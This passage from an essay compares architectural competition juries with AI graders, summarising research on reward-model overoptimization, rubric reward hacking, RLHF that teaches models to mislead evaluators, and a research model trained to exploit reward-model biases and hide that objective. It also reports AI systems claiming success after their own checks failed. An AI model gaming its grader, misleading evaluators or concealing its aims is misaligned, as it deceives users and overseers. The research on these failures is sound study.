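| Liu and colleagues | 17 | Attractive screenshots | Usability | 0.86 |
| Liu and colleagues | 17 | Attractive screenshots | Required functions that work | 0.81 |
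| Guo and colleagues, web apps | 14 | Controls in the right place | Controls that respond | 0.66 |
| *WebRISE*, text requests | 14 | Attractive pages | Actions that work | 0.41 |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 | Likeness to the original | Interactions that work | 0.31 |

The correlations are all positive, so models that make better-looking apps tend to make apps that work better. But with so few models, the two lowest correlations could be due to chance. The studies also set different tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't specify what the controls should do, so models had to infer from the picture that a cart should keep its contents. An AI judge did most of their scoring from code and screenshots, though its ranking matched that of people who tried 45 of the apps.

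In one extreme case from *WebRISE*, a Qwen model scored 80.8 out of 100 for looks, but only 15.5% of the tested actions worked. That rose to 49.5% when the model was given a video of the intended page in use. Guo and colleagues report that 90.1% of the web apps they audited had at least one control that didn't respond. An app with a few hundred controls will usually have at least one dead control even if only 1% of them fail, so the average score for behaviour, 0.54 out of 1, is better evidence that many controls didn't work as they should.

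In Liu and colleagues' study, the correlation between looks and usability was 0.85 for the models' average scores but only 0.36 for individual apps. If the scores follow bell curves, the better-looking of two apps is also more usable about 62% of the time, while the model whose apps look better on average also makes more usable ones about 82% of the time. Averaging over 369 apps cancels out much of the random variation among them, as well as errors in the AI judge's scores. Because those errors remain in the scores for single apps, the true correlation there may be somewhat stronger than 0.36.

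Someone using a ranking to choose which model to subscribe to can learn a fair amount from screenshots. But a reward model has to choose between individual outputs, as a competition jury does, and for that choice a good picture is much weaker evidence of what works.

### Do people who can click vote differently?

Visitors to Code Arena can use both web apps before they vote. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI judge could predict these votes from different information about the apps. They used 6,858 votes, limited to people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the apps. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone. A screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and a record of an AI agent using the apps raised it to 69.1%.

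Using the apps therefore improved the judge's predictions by only 1.5 percentage points over code and a picture alone, and it didn't help a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, at all. Perhaps voters care mostly about what they see first. But Chi and colleagues left out apps that failed to build, and the AI agent, which was limited to 30 actions, may have missed faults that people ran into.

Playing the game helped more when the judge had to decide whether a feature worked. The code for a jump can look reasonable even if the character falls through the floor. In games with known faults, a judge that could only read the code correctly identified 63.0% of the broken features, while one that also played the game identified 71.1%. Both did well on features that worked.

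Liu and colleagues agreed with human votes on 85.3% of 197 pairs of apps. Reviewers had first corrected the votes they thought irresponsible, so this figure is not comparable with the 69.1% for votes that nobody corrected. When Liu and colleagues gave the two apps widely different scores, they disagreed with the human vote in only one of 50 cases. In that case, the voter had chosen a polished app that crashed during its main task over a plainer one that worked.

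The choice may be sensible for a voter who plans to keep working on the app, because a crash can be easier to repair than a poor design, though it looks foolish if the voter wanted to use the app that afternoon. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent that could try out its own repairs fixed about three quarters of the broken features within five attempts. Juries take a similar risk when they choose a design with a doubtful façade and invite the architect to rework it. But an arena records only the vote, so a reward model trained on it has no information about whether the voter forgave the crash or never noticed it.

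AI judges seem to have the same difficulty as people in telling whether something works or merely looks complete. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of generated web pages, reports this problem in both its judge and its human raters. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) reports 94.4% consistency between its ranking of models and people's votes. It ranked o3-mini slightly higher than voters did because the model's code was robust, a quality that voters may undervalue. Close agreement with votes is good evidence that a judge has learned people's preferences, including their tendency to overlook certain qualities.

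### Professionals comparing finished documents

The judges in OpenAI's *GDPval* had more time and knowledge. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same field compared unlabeled finished work by AI models and by a human expert, including documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than a first-round competition entry is likely to get.

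Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Its particular strength was layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost to the human expert mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude most often lost because it hadn't fully followed the instructions.

These results could mean that good layout made up for weaker content even with expert graders, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to put a competitor first. But other explanations are possible. GPT-5 did better on tasks that needed only text and Claude on those that needed PDFs, slides or spreadsheets, so how they compare overall depends on the mix of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also ran Claude through its own app, to use its file-making tools, and gave OpenAI's models a different set of tools. Graders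 could sometimes guess from the style which model had written something.

GPT-5 made serious formatting errors. Black squares appeared in over half of its PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting faults. When a new prompt told it to convert its files to images and look at them, the squares disappeared and the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, but this gain can't all be attributed to better layout, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and to avoid wordiness.

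Two experts reached the same verdict 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably about taste, since a grader who values a clear summary and one who values complete tables can both be right about the same report.

### When layout is part of the work

Appearance affects how well some work does its job. A black square over a number makes the number unreadable. The layout of a slide deck determines whether people at the back of the room can follow the argument, so a grader who marks down an overcrowded slide is judging performance. So is a grader who marks down a web page because its pale grey text is hard to read. In these cases the grader sees what the user will see, and style control would remove part of the quality it is supposed to reveal.

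A screenshot of a broken app is different because it doesn't show the fault. Two apps can have identical screenshots when only one saves the customer's order. Improving the layout of the other makes it look more finished but no more useful. An AI system's account of its own work can mislead in the same way. In 8.3% of the development records that Guo and colleagues examined, the system reported success after one of its own checks had failed.

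Many documents combine both cases. A budget spreadsheet with clear headings and aligned columns is easier to use, but it can still have a formula that leaves out the last row. A grader sees a crooked column at a glance but finds the missing row only by checking the formula or adding up the figures. Even a grader who cares far more about the total than about the columns may therefore end up rewarding neat columns.

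## What happens when a model is trained to please its grader

A grader who overrates neat columns will sometimes pick the wrong spreadsheet. That choice alone doesn't change the model, but if a developer trains the model on the grader's scores, the mistake affects how the model makes every later spreadsheet.

### A robot hand and a backflip

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of training that pleased the graders but missed the goal. OpenAI trained simulated robots with RLHF, in which a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the one closer to the goal. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to stop between the camera and the ball, where it only looked as if it had grasped it.

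On a flat screen, a hand holding a ball looks much like a hand hovering in front of one, and hovering is presumably easier to learn. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. Lang and colleagues' theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened predicts this kind of failure.

The same method taught another simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own reward formula, but thought it produced a less elegant backflip. A viewer can see a whole backflip on a screen, so approval was a good guide to performance here.

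### How far to push a score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as developers optimize harder for a score. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. Finally, they optimized for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

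The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves, and β reflects how strongly further optimization lowers it. (This is not the β in the RLHF formula, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

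For best-of-n, the number of answers n determines d, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

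In this example, the first four answers bring almost two thirds of the possible gain, and going well past the peak loses little of that gain at first. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Training moves a model much further than selection does, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Comparing the two methods by d is therefore misleading. They look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, training needed a larger rise in proxy score than selection for the same real improvement, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

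Training is easier to overdo in practice, though that doesn't make it simply the worse method. Choosing from 60,000 answers means generating that many for every request, and most developers will stop long before then because it costs too much. A developer who trains a model can easily continue past the peak, especially if they see only the proxy score, which is still rising.

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall in the gold score, since a larger field still produced a better winner in the bell-curve example. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result and conclude that ordinary random errors can't explain their falling curves. They suspect that optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long.

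Optimizing against larger proxies trained on more comparisons produced better gold scores. Penalizing KL divergence worked much like stopping training early, because it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out mistakes that people make, like approving of the hovering hand. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the training formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so it has the same limitation.

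### Can training mislead people?

Overoptimization would matter less if people could easily spot bad answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could do this, using two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available to them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model produced them, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

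For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public arena like the French one. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
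|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' accuracy barely improved in any of them. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes for both reading models and spending slightly longer on the later programs.

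After RLHF, the wrong outputs were harder to catch. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it backed some of them with invented statistics. The programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them.

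The training behind these figures had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models saw no passage at all. When the model couldn't find the answer, the reward model couldn't check it either, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

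Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with arena votes, using a newer language model and giving both the model and the grader the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy didn't fall, but it stayed close to chance, so much of the improvement seems to come from having the full passages.

They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The corrected model may make fewer mistakes, but people may still find the remaining ones more convincing. The programming result may be more robust because its reward came from running code, but training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward also deliberately imitated the evaluators' weak tests, so it's less surprising that the programs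 passed them.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for people's approval can create an incentive to mislead them. Their result suggests that this incentive matters less when being right is a practical way to earn the reward. A check by Wen and colleagues is consistent with this. When they rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often.

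AI judges can do similar damage when they lack information, even if nobody trains a model on their verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that revised its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge couldn't see the material that the answers had to respect, the revised answers were worse than the first drafts on two kinds of task. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with every round of feedback.

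### Better scores from the same model

A developer can also raise scores without training the model that writes the answers. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to write a text to go before each task. A second model, which stayed unchanged, read this text and answered. An AI judge scored only the answer, from 1 to 10, and that score was the first model's reward.

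The smallest answering model's average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93, and the largest model's rose from 8.06 to 8.22. The added texts also raised scores from judges not used in training. But the answers were no more accurate (44.2% with the added text, 45.9% without), and expert raters gave the two sets almost identical marks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute the higher scores to better structure and presentation.

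This is about as clear an example of appeal as training can produce, since approval rose and two separate checks found no gain in quality. The optimizer also needs to know very little about the judge. Some of the most effective opening texts were gibberish that no person would have thought of writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports another case, in which an automated loop for improving an AI agent found wording that its judge favored, although nothing in the loop's earlier revisions had pointed to that wording.

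### Training against written criteria

Developers can reward a model for meeting written criteria instead of using a single overall score. Each request comes with a checklist, an AI judge decides which items the answer satisfies, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those items. This looks safer than a reward model because anyone can read the checklist, as they can read a competition brief.

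In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and showed the answers to a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

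With the weak judge, the share of new credit for medical answers that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked, so they couldn't be used to tell when to stop training.

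Even with a better judge, the checklists were a second problem. When the panel used the checklist for the medical questions, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of requests. Without the checklist, the same three panel members preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

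Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the checklists' weight went to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format. Less than 9% went to avoiding a fault or to claims that the judge had to verify. As training progressed, the answers got longer and contained more wrong claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with different checklists to test the cause. Checklists probably reward inclusion because it is much easier to list what an answer about fever should mention than all the ways it could mislead a parent.

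*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more direct test of the incentive. Before training anything, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they reworded an answer. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

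They then trained a small Qwen model on such a reward. Its score for covering the checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly told someone to seek emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including the one against burying the referral in text.

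Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the score on the physicians' criteria, so length was only part of the problem. The researchers blame the way the points are added up. If every criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for a missed emergency with easy reminders about drinking water. The same thing can happen when a jury adds up points. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalising length made a model overconfident and less accurate.

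Some answers from trained models stated that they were correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge could give such answers high scores, and that the scores fell once the judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. A competition entry would be doing the same thing if it described its own daylight as excellent.

### Is the second judge right?

In most of these experiments, the evidence that quality fell comes from another AI judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, which adds a noise term to the earlier formula S = V + A. But nobody can observe V for an open-ended answer, and the second judge has biases too.

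*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial answer by comparing how two judges' scores change during training. If the second judge is merely stricter, its scores will be lower throughout, but they won't fall while the first judge's scores rise. This is a good argument against a fixed bias, but not against one that grows as the answers change. A judge that marks down long answers will give lower and lower scores to a model whose answers keep getting longer, whether or not the advice in them gets worse.

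That could exaggerate the decline in the medical experiments. The physicians' criteria are better evidence than a judge's overall preference because they cover specific things a patient needs. But an AI judge applied those criteria too, and no doctor reread the answers.

The same two AI judges also found improvements in writing and dialogue. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate model for each with the same kind of summed reward, and both judges preferred the trained models to the untrained one when comparing them without seeing any criteria. In writing, neither judge chose the untrained model in more than 1.4% of pairs. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model, but the other preferred the untrained one in 90% of pairs, so the comparison there is inconclusive.

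Training doesn't always make answers longer either. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on complex instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each. On 81 requests held out for testing, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became a third shorter. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and some criteria about facts and content remained unmet. With so few requests, luck could explain part of the rise, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive.

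In these runs, the effect of training seems to depend heavily on the task and the reward. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and got the same pattern. That is some evidence that size alone doesn't help, but it is weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers also use many rewards at once.

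### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

In all these cases, training reinforced whatever scored well. A model might also learn a more general tendency to do anything its graders are known to like. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic so that other researchers could practise detecting this tendency.

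The researchers began by inventing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained a language model on fake articles, research papers and company memos describing these biases. This alone barely changed how often the model's answers fitted the biases. Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

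The model then also exploited the five remaining biases more often, and it picked up new ones from its instructions. In one test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers with code blocks, the boxes in which chatbots display program code. When the researchers asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put a pointless code block in its answer.

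Learning 47 separate habits would not by itself explain this behavior. The model acted like an architect who had won prizes with pictures of glass, read that the next jury liked timber, and added timber to a building that didn't need it. Architects can adapt like this without special training. The finding is that a language model can also adapt to a preference that no reward had reinforced.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the result with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same fake documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Their model also exploited biases that the training had left out. When they trained only on high-scoring answers, the model generalised less well.

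In one answer, the model explained photosynthesis, restated an efficiency of 3.5% as "roughly 1:28 odds", and recommended two documentaries. All of this followed from the invented biases, though a reader could easily mistake the recommendations for helpfulness.

Neither experiment shows that ordinary training produces this tendency. The documents spelled out the biases, and the researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting nearly all of them. A model could plausibly learn about such biases in ordinary training, though, because real papers about the biases of reward models are public and developers train language models on public text.

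Both teams also trained their models to hide what they were doing. Before that training, the Llama model answered, when asked about its odd habits, that reward models favoured them. Afterwards it described them as a way of making information accessible. In Anthropic's exercise, three of the four teams that investigated the original model worked out what it was doing. Those three had access to its training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

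## Remedies tried in architecture and in AI

Architects, planners and AI developers have tried to stop appeal from deciding the outcome by changing what the evaluator sees, how the evaluator judges it, and what happens when the finished work falls short of its presentation. AI developers have measured the effects far more often, because they can run the same grader with and without the remedy.

### Rules for pictures

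Stephen Sheppard, who studies landscape images, proposed a code of ethics for them in 2001. It calls on their makers to use accurate pictures from representative viewpoints and to be open about how they produced them. Downes and Lange report that he saw a gap in the rules, which covered the text of environmental impact statements but generally not the pictures. He also expected lawsuits over differences between the pictures and the finished projects.

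Wind farms are the main exception. In 2006 Scottish Natural Heritage, a public agency, published guidance on how to picture them. A common complaint is that wide-angle images make turbines look too small. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a 100-metre turbine from two kilometres away with a full-frame digital camera, then prints the uncropped image at a width of 36 cm. The turbine is 12 mm tall on paper if the lens is 24 mm, and about 38 mm tall if it is 75 mm. Both prints are accurate when viewed from the right distance, which is 24 cm for the wide-angle print and 75 cm for the other. From half a metre away, the turbine in the wide-angle print looks less than half its real apparent size.

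Specialists in wind-farm images recommend lenses of 70 to 80 mm. This corrects the turbines' apparent size, but a developer can still choose a viewpoint behind a hedge, and a narrower view leaves out more of the surrounding landscape. Guidance may not prevent abuse. In 2010 critics were still accusing developers of misrepresenting turbines at several Scottish sites, though some of those pictures may have been older than the guidance. Downes and Lange think strict guidelines could do harm as well as good. They would start by having illustrators disclose their methods.

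A competition organiser could borrow the idea and specify the lens, the viewpoints and an overcast sky. The illustrator could still brighten the picture of a dark classroom afterwards, so someone would have to check it against a daylight calculation.

### Correcting scores for style

AI developers could convert every answer to plain text before grading it, but they would lose the headings and lists that help readers. They can instead leave the answer unchanged and correct its score. The simplest correction subtracts a small amount for every character. Another uses a regression to estimate how much an answer's length usually contributes to its score, then subtracts that amount.

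Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, propose CIRM, a method that changes activity inside the reward model. It targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, words copied from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. They run 500 examples through the reward model, record the activity of each neuron (one of the small units whose outputs determine the score), and find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each feature. When the reward model grades an answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples. Every answer then gets the same values on these neurons, so they can't make one answer score higher than another.

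The table shows the results on RM-Bench, where style favours the right answer in the easy comparisons and the wrong one in the hard ones.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, uncorrected | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM 2B, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM 2B, regression on length | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM 2B, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
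| FsfairX 7B, uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX 7B, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX 7B, regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX 7B, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

CIRM does little damage on the easy comparisons, but it doesn't help much on the hard ones and makes FsfairX slightly worse. The crude length penalty gives both models better overall accuracy. The regression makes FsfairX much more accurate when the right answer is plainly written and much less accurate when it is elaborate, which suggests that it has replaced a bias toward elaborate style with a bias against it.

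The case for CIRM is stronger when developers use the corrected scores for training. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of answers that each reward model had ranked, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's answers with its own. With GRM as the reward model, CIRM raised the win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. But GPT-4 Turbo may favour long answers. On a length-adjusted win rate, the penalty did best, at 44.5%, against 41.9% for CIRM and 37.5% with no correction.

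In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues change only the last step of the reward model, where it multiplies each number in its internal description of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the description had two numbers, one for accuracy and one for length, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A correct, short answer with the description (2, 1) would score 2.5, and a wrong, long one with (1, 4) would score 3. Setting the second weight to zero changes the scores to 2 and 1, so the correct answer scores higher.

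Real descriptions contain thousands of numbers, and none of them is labelled "length". The method therefore has three steps:

1. Liu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to detect features such as length, confidence and flattery in the description. It learns from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that deliberately change one feature.
2. For each feature, they find the direction C in which the description moves as the feature increases. They then reduce the weights w along that direction: new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C. In the example, C is (0, 1) and λ is 1. In a real model the length direction may also contain signs of quality, so they limit how much accuracy the edit may cost on ordinary pairs.
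3. For a new set of answers, they rank the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. They apply the highest-ranked edit, or several. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are better.

With several edits, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On pairs of real answers where style conflicts with the user's vote, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Retraining the reward models, the better of two alternatives tested, improved accuracy on the hard comparisons about half as much as the edits did.

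These improvements are larger than CIRM's, but in all three tests the wrong answer is the more stylish one, so a reward model that simply penalized style would also improve on them. The limit on lost accuracy makes this less likely. An accuracy of 50.8% is about what guessing would give, so the edited models were mostly no longer misled on those pairs but had not learned to pick the answer the user preferred. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to select answers and to train two language models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers less wordy and less flattering, with about the same quality.

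### When pressure moves to another bias

A correction can reduce the bias it targets as intended and still make the trained model worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model using a reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (word fragments), and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
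|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and its tendency to give in to users didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

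A likely reason is that a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" adds words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Dropping the hedge therefore reduces the length penalty and may also raise the rest of the score. The shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning, so the trivia results don't show that overconfidence itself caused the errors.

A small calculation shows how fixing one bias can strengthen another that nobody touched. Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, and each feature has variance 1 among the starting model's answers. If the features follow bell curves and β in the RLHF formula is 1, training raises average confidence by

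weight on confidence + covariance × weight on length,

where the covariance measures how the two features vary together. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Removing the reward for length makes it rise by 1, and replacing that reward with an equal penalty makes it rise by 1.5. The old liking for long answers had been holding confidence down. With a covariance of +0.5, removing the reward for length would have reduced the rise in confidence, from 1.5 to 1.

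Substitution therefore requires that the grader reward several features and that those features be related in the answers. Lamparth and colleagues found that length and flattery were related in 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict. Other readers had judged these people to be in the wrong, and answers that took their side anyway were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could push a model toward such answers, though it didn't in the Llama experiment.

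The usual tests miss the problem because developers check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens after training:

| Quality of the trained model's answers | Other biases stay the same | Other biases shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
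| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that a corrected reward model with the same results on a fixed test can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, depending on which language model the developer then trains. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the test. Developers can tell the outcomes apart by testing answers from models trained with and without the correction and measuring the other biases too, although this covers only the biases someone thought to measure.

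They then retested the regression on length that had given uneven results in the RM-Bench table. Across all requests together, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but this figure was close to irrelevant because choosing among answers always happens within a single request. Among answers to the same request, the four most recent reward models now scored shorter ones higher on one benchmark, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their earlier bias for or against length. On school arithmetic, all five models scored longer answers higher.

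None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made results worse in at least some setting, twelve improved the trained model's answers but weren't fully checked for other biases, and the remaining 13 came with no measurement of the trained model's quality. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that most of the corrections fail. How often substitution happens in commercial training is also unknown, because the end-to-end demonstration used one small model and one reward model.

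### Technical checks before the verdict

Competition organisers can more easily change how the jury judges, because they can include an engineer in the deliberations. *SNARC* (2004), a manual from the Swiss society of engineers and architects (SIA), describes how to check the environmental quality of competition entries. The jury first draws up a shortlist. A specialist then assesses those designs before the second jury day, presents a report and joins the deliberations. Checking more than about ten entries takes too much work.

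Two of the ten criteria measure how much of the site stays green or lets rain soak in. Three estimate the energy needed to excavate the site, build the shell and heat the building for 30 years. The other five are verbal assessments of the structure, the routes for pipes and ducts, the building's outer skin, and protection from summer heat and noise.

The energy figures are rough but consistent. For the shell, the specialist multiplies the floor area by a standard figure for the type of construction, then adjusts for shape and windows. If a school has 5,000 square metres of floor and the standard figure is 3 gigajoules per square metre, the first estimate is 15,000 gigajoules. If the school is large and very compact, the specialist multiplies this by 0.85 to get 12,750. Entrants don't have to supply energy calculations, partly because trials had shown that their heating figures were often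 wrong and hard to follow.

SIA advises against combining the criteria into one score because they measure such different things. By contrast, *Development of sustainable building standards* describes a form and a formula for ranking competition entries in Graz, Austria, on sustainability. In a real competition there, all the entrants addressed the required topics, and outside experts were able to assess the results. This shows that the procedure is workable, but not that it leads to better buildings.

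SNARC has had a longer trial. Two Swiss architects' and engineers' associations objected to the first version in 2001, fearing that it would exclude good designs and create extra work. Over the next two years, specialists used SNARC on about 200 designs in more than 30 competitions and commissioned studies. The project team, which included representatives of both associations, concluded that it was helpful and hadn't reduced the variety of designs. The team also sharply cut the number of criteria, but SIA's competitions commission still worried about the workload. Nobody compared the juries' choices with those they would have made without SNARC, so its effect on the winners is unknown.

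A check of the shortlist also comes too late for designs the jury has already dropped. At the Austrian school competition that Pont and colleagues studied, the jury dropped the design with the second-lowest heating demand in the first round. SIA addresses this by having the specialist give a first opinion while the jury is still drawing up the shortlist.

None of the ten criteria is about daylight, although the manual acknowledges that good daylight and a compact shape can conflict. A jury that relied on SNARC alone could therefore repeat the mistake of the Norwegian juries that chose compact schools with dark classrooms. The architects on the jury are supposed to prevent this, and Swiss practice still depends heavily on who they are. Mobiglia (2019), in *Sustainability Assessment in Architectural Competitions in Switzerland*, notes that the national competition rules don't mention sustainable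 development and leave it to the people involved. Sintzel (2026) advises organisers to include several kinds of expertise on the jury and in the preliminary check.

### Surveys and running code

Nasar recommends surveying the public before the jury decides. The Wexner Center's jury would at least have learned from such a survey that people preferred other designs, but no one has compared buildings chosen with and without one.

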